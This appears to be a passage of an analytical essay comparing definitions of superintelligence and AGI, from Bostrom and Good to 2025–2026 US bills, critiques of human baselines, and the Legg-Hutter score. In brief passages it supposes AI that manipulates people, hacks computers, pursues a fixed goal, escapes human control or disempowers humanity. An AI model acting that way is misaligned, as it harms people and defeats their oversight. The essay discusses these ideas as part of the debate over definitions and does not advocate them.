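Companies and campaigners use shorter definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This already requires a system to be better than people, but not by any particular amount. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, forecasting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". It also reports Elon Musk's predictions of AI more intelligent than any single human and, for 2030, AI that exceeds all humans combined.

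The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes a superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", without making Musk's distinction. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and a machine could beat any individual at every task yet lose to a large organisation. The ambiguity matters little in a petition, because signatories need only agree on roughly what they oppose. The Future of Life Institute was already publicising the statement on 22 October 2025, and it has since collected more than 71,000 signatures.

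The American bills that define superintelligence set a lower threshold than the campaigners do. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It must also be able to operate autonomously for long periods and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all these characteristics.

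A system that only equals people can therefore be a superintelligence under this bill. The wording would matter less in practice because developers' duties do not depend on it. A developer that trained a system with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in a testing programme, whether or not the system was superintelligent. Officials would mainly use the definition to know what to look out for and report to Congress.

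Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence outright, so its definition would matter much more. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, uses almost the same definition as Hawley and Blumenthal but replaces "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range of domains or tasks". It does not require autonomy or self-modification. A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people on other tasks.

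News reports give a different threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses "exceeds". If the law uses "match", the ban starts at human level. A violation could bring up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would want to know which word applies and which humans are the baseline. Genewein and colleagues consider current models already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to be AGI. If the baseline is a typical person, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. The sponsors probably don't want that, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped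 for.

| Definition | Which humans | Margin | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, superintelligence | every human | "greatly surpasses" | most professions |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90th-percentile professionals in 2025 | any | every mainly non-physical occupation, 90% of tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | reliably better and perhaps 10 times faster | virtually all tasks and domains |
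| Chojecki, superintelligence | expert teams, or the best automated systems | statistically reliable | every family of tasks tested |
| OpenAI's charter, AGI | "humans" | any | most economically valuable work |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence | "all humans" | "significantly" | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, ASI | unspecified | none | most domains or tasks |
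| Sanders and Casar, ASI | unspecified | none | a broad range of domains or tasks |

### How much of this comes from Bostrom

Bostrom's influence is easiest to establish among academic writers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Erler and Müller, and Wilks all quote the 2014 book when they discuss what superintelligence means, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* quotes its three types. Müller and Bostrom also quote the 2014 definition, but a paper Bostrom co-wrote is not evidence of his influence on others.

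Genewein and colleagues probably took the phrase "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity" from Bostrom, directly or through other writers, though the link is less certain here. The phrase is very close to his "virtually all domains of interest", and they cite his book when discussing the risks of AI and intelligence explosions. Where they define ASI, however, they refer instead to *Levels of AGI* and to the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence.

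The *Statement on Superintelligence* names neither Bostrom nor Good. Its phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" resembles Bostrom's wording, while "all humans" is closer to Good's machine that surpasses "any man however clever". Comparing AI with humans is too common for these similarities to show which definition the statement drew on, if either. METR quotes a definition of AGI from 1997, the year of Bostrom's first draft, which already describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".

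The two bills probably draw more on definitions of AGI than on Bostrom's or Good's definitions. Bostrom and Good both required a machine to be far better than people, whereas METR uses the phrase "match or exceed" to explain what AGI means. Sanders and Casar's wording is so close to Hawley and Blumenthal's that they or their staff very likely adapted it from the earlier bill.

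## The case against defining superintelligence by comparison with humans

The definitions above differ in which humans they compare machines with, how large a lead a machine needs and how many tasks count. Some critics argue that human ability is a poor measure of intelligence, no matter how carefully a definition specifies it.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people change their minds about what requires intelligence. Mastery of chess seemed a pinnacle of human intellect until computers achieved it. The standard is vague because nobody knows how to add up a system's strengths and weaknesses. A researcher could list every type of cognitive task, weight each one and calculate that a system scores 3.56, but equally plausible weights would give a very different score. The standard is arguably unprincipled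 because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could also serve as the standard.

The complaint about shifting is the easiest to answer, because changing opinions about chess do not affect who wins. The charge of lacking principle has some force if the aim is to define intelligence in the abstract, but much less if it is to judge whether machines could replace or overpower people. Vagueness is the serious problem, because better tests would not remove it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that there are so many possible goals and environments that any single ranking must be arbitrary.

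Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, objects to the graph of rising intelligence in Bostrom's book. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is bad at most things people do well. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

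The lack of a single scale for comparing abilities matters for machines with uneven abilities, but much less for a machine that is better than people at everything. Suppose a person scores 6 at mathematics, 5 at negotiation and 7 at planning, and a machine scores 9, 8 and 9. The machine is ahead however the tasks are weighted. If it scores only 3 at negotiation, it leads by 21 to 18 when the three tasks count equally, but trails by 28 to 27 when negotiation counts three times as much as each of the others.

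### Savant systems and the evidence of 2026

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to stay uneven. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others. She includes chatbots, which are more versatile than a chess program and surpass people in several ways but have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. To give a chatbot ordinary human abilities, developers would have to make it worse at some things and better at others. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect AI to become human-like before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

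Genewein and colleagues discuss one possible reason for the unevenness, drawn from an argument by N. Lawrence. People can communicate only a small part of what they think, which forces them to build deep models of the world and of one another. Machines exchange data much faster, so they may never need such models and may not develop them. Genewein and colleagues think training on human data helps somewhat but are unsure whether it is enough.

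Results from 2026 show how uneven AI can be. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

Models had more trouble with routine work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six models did on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graders marking the work against that standard gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

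These results use different human baselines. A new proof goes beyond what any mathematician had achieved on the problem. Epoch's standard is a specialist employee's work, which most people couldn't match either. Compared with a typical person, the same models might look far less uneven.

Particular weaknesses may not last either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published three weeks before the newer results, reported that the leading models averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points with the next release. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction is about the general pattern, so it could hold even if every weakness known today disappeared and others were found.

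Epoch's own index shows that a single score can hide differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. The overall ranking would therefore mislead a company choosing a model for programming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", where "jagged" means that its abilities are uneven.

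### Counting domains

Bostrom's 2014 definition does not require an overall score. An evaluator can compare a machine with people one domain at a time and check whether it is far ahead in virtually all of them. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence has no single scale. Under this definition, the models Epoch tested are clearly not superintelligent.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" is hard to apply because the result depends on how an evaluator divides human thought into domains. Suppose one evaluator counts 20 domains and finds that a machine outperforms humans in 19. A second evaluator agrees about those results but divides the remaining domain into ten narrower ones, and humans do better in all ten. By the second count, the same machine outperforms humans in only 19 of 29 domains.

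| How the evaluator divides the domains | Total | Machine wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 broad domains | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| The lost domain becomes ten | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| One of the won domains becomes ten | 29 | 28 | 97% |

The machine plausibly qualifies as superintelligent at 95% and plainly does not at 66%, though the machine has not changed. The evaluator could keep the share at 95% by giving each of the ten narrow domains a tenth of the original weight. But that assumes the original 20 domains deserved equal weight, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel call that kind of choice arbitrary.

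Requiring a machine to win in every domain would remove the need to count domains, but evaluators would still have to decide how finely to divide them. A machine might write better legal documents on average than any lawyer and still be worse than some lawyers at writing wills. If the domains are narrow enough, some person will probably always win one of them, such as guessing what their own sister would like for her birthday. The words "of interest" help only if evaluators agree that such a loss is trivial. Bostrom's definition therefore works for machines that are far from the threshold or ahead almost everywhere, however anyone divides the domains. But it works badly for a machine with one large weakness, which is the kind Schneider expects.

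### Growth curves and the human range

Some of Bostrom's other arguments do need a scale. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describes the formula on p. 65 of the book:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does the work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance also stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

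Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear order. But a linear order is not enough. Suppose one researcher scores a machine's intelligence in successive years as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and another takes the base-2 logarithm and records 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both scales put the machine's versions in the same order, but intelligence grows exponentially on the first and steadily on the second. Choosing between them requires knowing what it means for one mind to be twice as intelligent as another.

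A growth argument can avoid this by using something measurable, such as the time a machine takes to design its successor. If the first design takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, even an endless series would take no more than 24 months. That would be an explosion in any reasonable sense, but an explosion in skill at designing AI. It would lead to superintelligence only if the new designs were also better at nearly everything else. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, doubts that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world in this way. He thinks intelligence is just a name for having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

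James Fodor argues that Bostrom's book shifts between three conceptions of intelligence. On p. 22 it is the ability to do the cognitive tasks that humans do, on pp. 70 and 76 it is a quantity that rises along one dimension, and on p. 107 it is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Fodor says that rapid self-improvement requires intelligence to be a single quantity, while a machine that can hack computers, manipulate people and do research needs the whole range of human abilities. But he argues that a machine with that range could also reflect on its own goals, so it would be unlikely to keep making paperclips as its only goal, though a machine skilled only at planning might. He concludes that no one conception makes all of Bostrom's claims plausible.

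Fodor is right about self-improvement, for the reasons just given, but less convincing about goals. A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains would also be very good at planning, so it would fit both the p. 22 and p. 107 conceptions. It could also be brilliant at analysing moral arguments without caring about their conclusions, as some learned people have been.

Bostrom's claim about the range of human ability has the same problem with scales. Following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he suggests (p. 70) that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, it matters little whether the human baseline is a typical person or the best one, because a quickly improving machine would pass both at nearly the same time. Human level would also be an unremarkable point on the scale, which is part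 of what the critics argue.

But comparing two gaps requires a scale with meaningful distances. Where researchers have one, the human range can look wide. Chess programs, for example, took about three decades to go from beating amateurs in tournaments to beating Kasparov. Bostrom may still be right about how far above Einstein a mind could be. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also quoted by Brundage, thought though that progress might hit a wall of complexity that limits human intelligence too. Kelly asked why humans could not already be at the maximum. The best chess programs play far better than any person, so humans are not at the maximum in chess.

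### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also object to the human baseline, arguing in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They say we mistake it for general intelligence because we cannot see our own blind spots. Evolution shaped us for survival in the physical world, so we find walking easier than chess.

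Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, as their main example. He is superb compared with other people, but the best programs are much better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is only less bad than other people.

The chess example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible. It doesn't show how to judge ability without a baseline, because "bad at chess" here means worse than today's computers. It also doesn't count against Bostrom, who never claimed that people are good at everything. His definition uses human performance only as a level to exceed, and it can serve that purpose even if human abilities are specialized.

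Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two men hold that a human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (an idealised computer), because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides have a point, but the practical limits matter more than what a brain could do in principle when comparing real machines with real people.

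Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose a different goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure an SAI by how quickly it learns new tasks. This is an improvement in one respect, because a test of learning speed can use unfamiliar tasks, whereas a fixed list of skills goes out of date and developers can train for it.

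Their definition of SAI still has to mention humans, because learning speed can be measured only against a set level of performance, and SAI uses human performance as that level. "Any task humans can do" is also broader than Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest", although their abstract narrows it to anything important. They don't explain how to decide which tasks have utility, so an evaluator would face the same choices about which tasks to include.

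They also doubt that one system should try to do everything, and would use separate AIs to fold proteins and fold laundry. Limited resources favour specialists, but the critics accept that a broad system could match them by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. If the parts were integrated well enough to count as one intellect, such a system could still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

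### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer a measure with no human baseline at all. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | the intelligence score of agent π |
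| π | the agent, as a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that π can expect in μ |
| K(μ) | the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ |

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter use this weighting because they want agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to do well on average.

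Deep Blue gets a low score, which is consistent with Bostrom's view of it. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue earns little reward in the others. A very simple learner that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit basic patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will stop. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and develop an approximation instead.

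A deeper problem is that K depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter call it nearly independent of this choice. But K is an exponent in the formula, so if a switch shortens one environment's description by 20 bits, that environment's weight rises by a factor of about a million.

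In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the score "entirely subjective" because it depends so heavily on the choice of machine. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Using similar constructions, they prove that an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score, while AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, can score close to zero.

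These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say researchers should consider them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A definition could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. The result mathematically supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim about weights, since it shows that a formula covering every computable environment still contains an arbitrary choice.

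Even with a sensible machine, the score may measure the wrong things. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, which is very few for something like an office or a laboratory, can add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the total. Legg and Hutter would reply that an agent with a very high score must also do reasonably well in many complex environments. That may be true of agents near the theoretical maximum, but the score would be little use for comparing two systems that differ mainly in how well they run a company.

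The score also has no threshold at which superintelligence begins. AIXI gets the maximum score, but no computer can run it, and a researcher would need to know roughly what humans score to set a threshold below that. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, uses the score only as informal grounding and defines ASI by comparison with groups of human experts. It also suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the score to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, and someone would again have to decide which tasks interest people.
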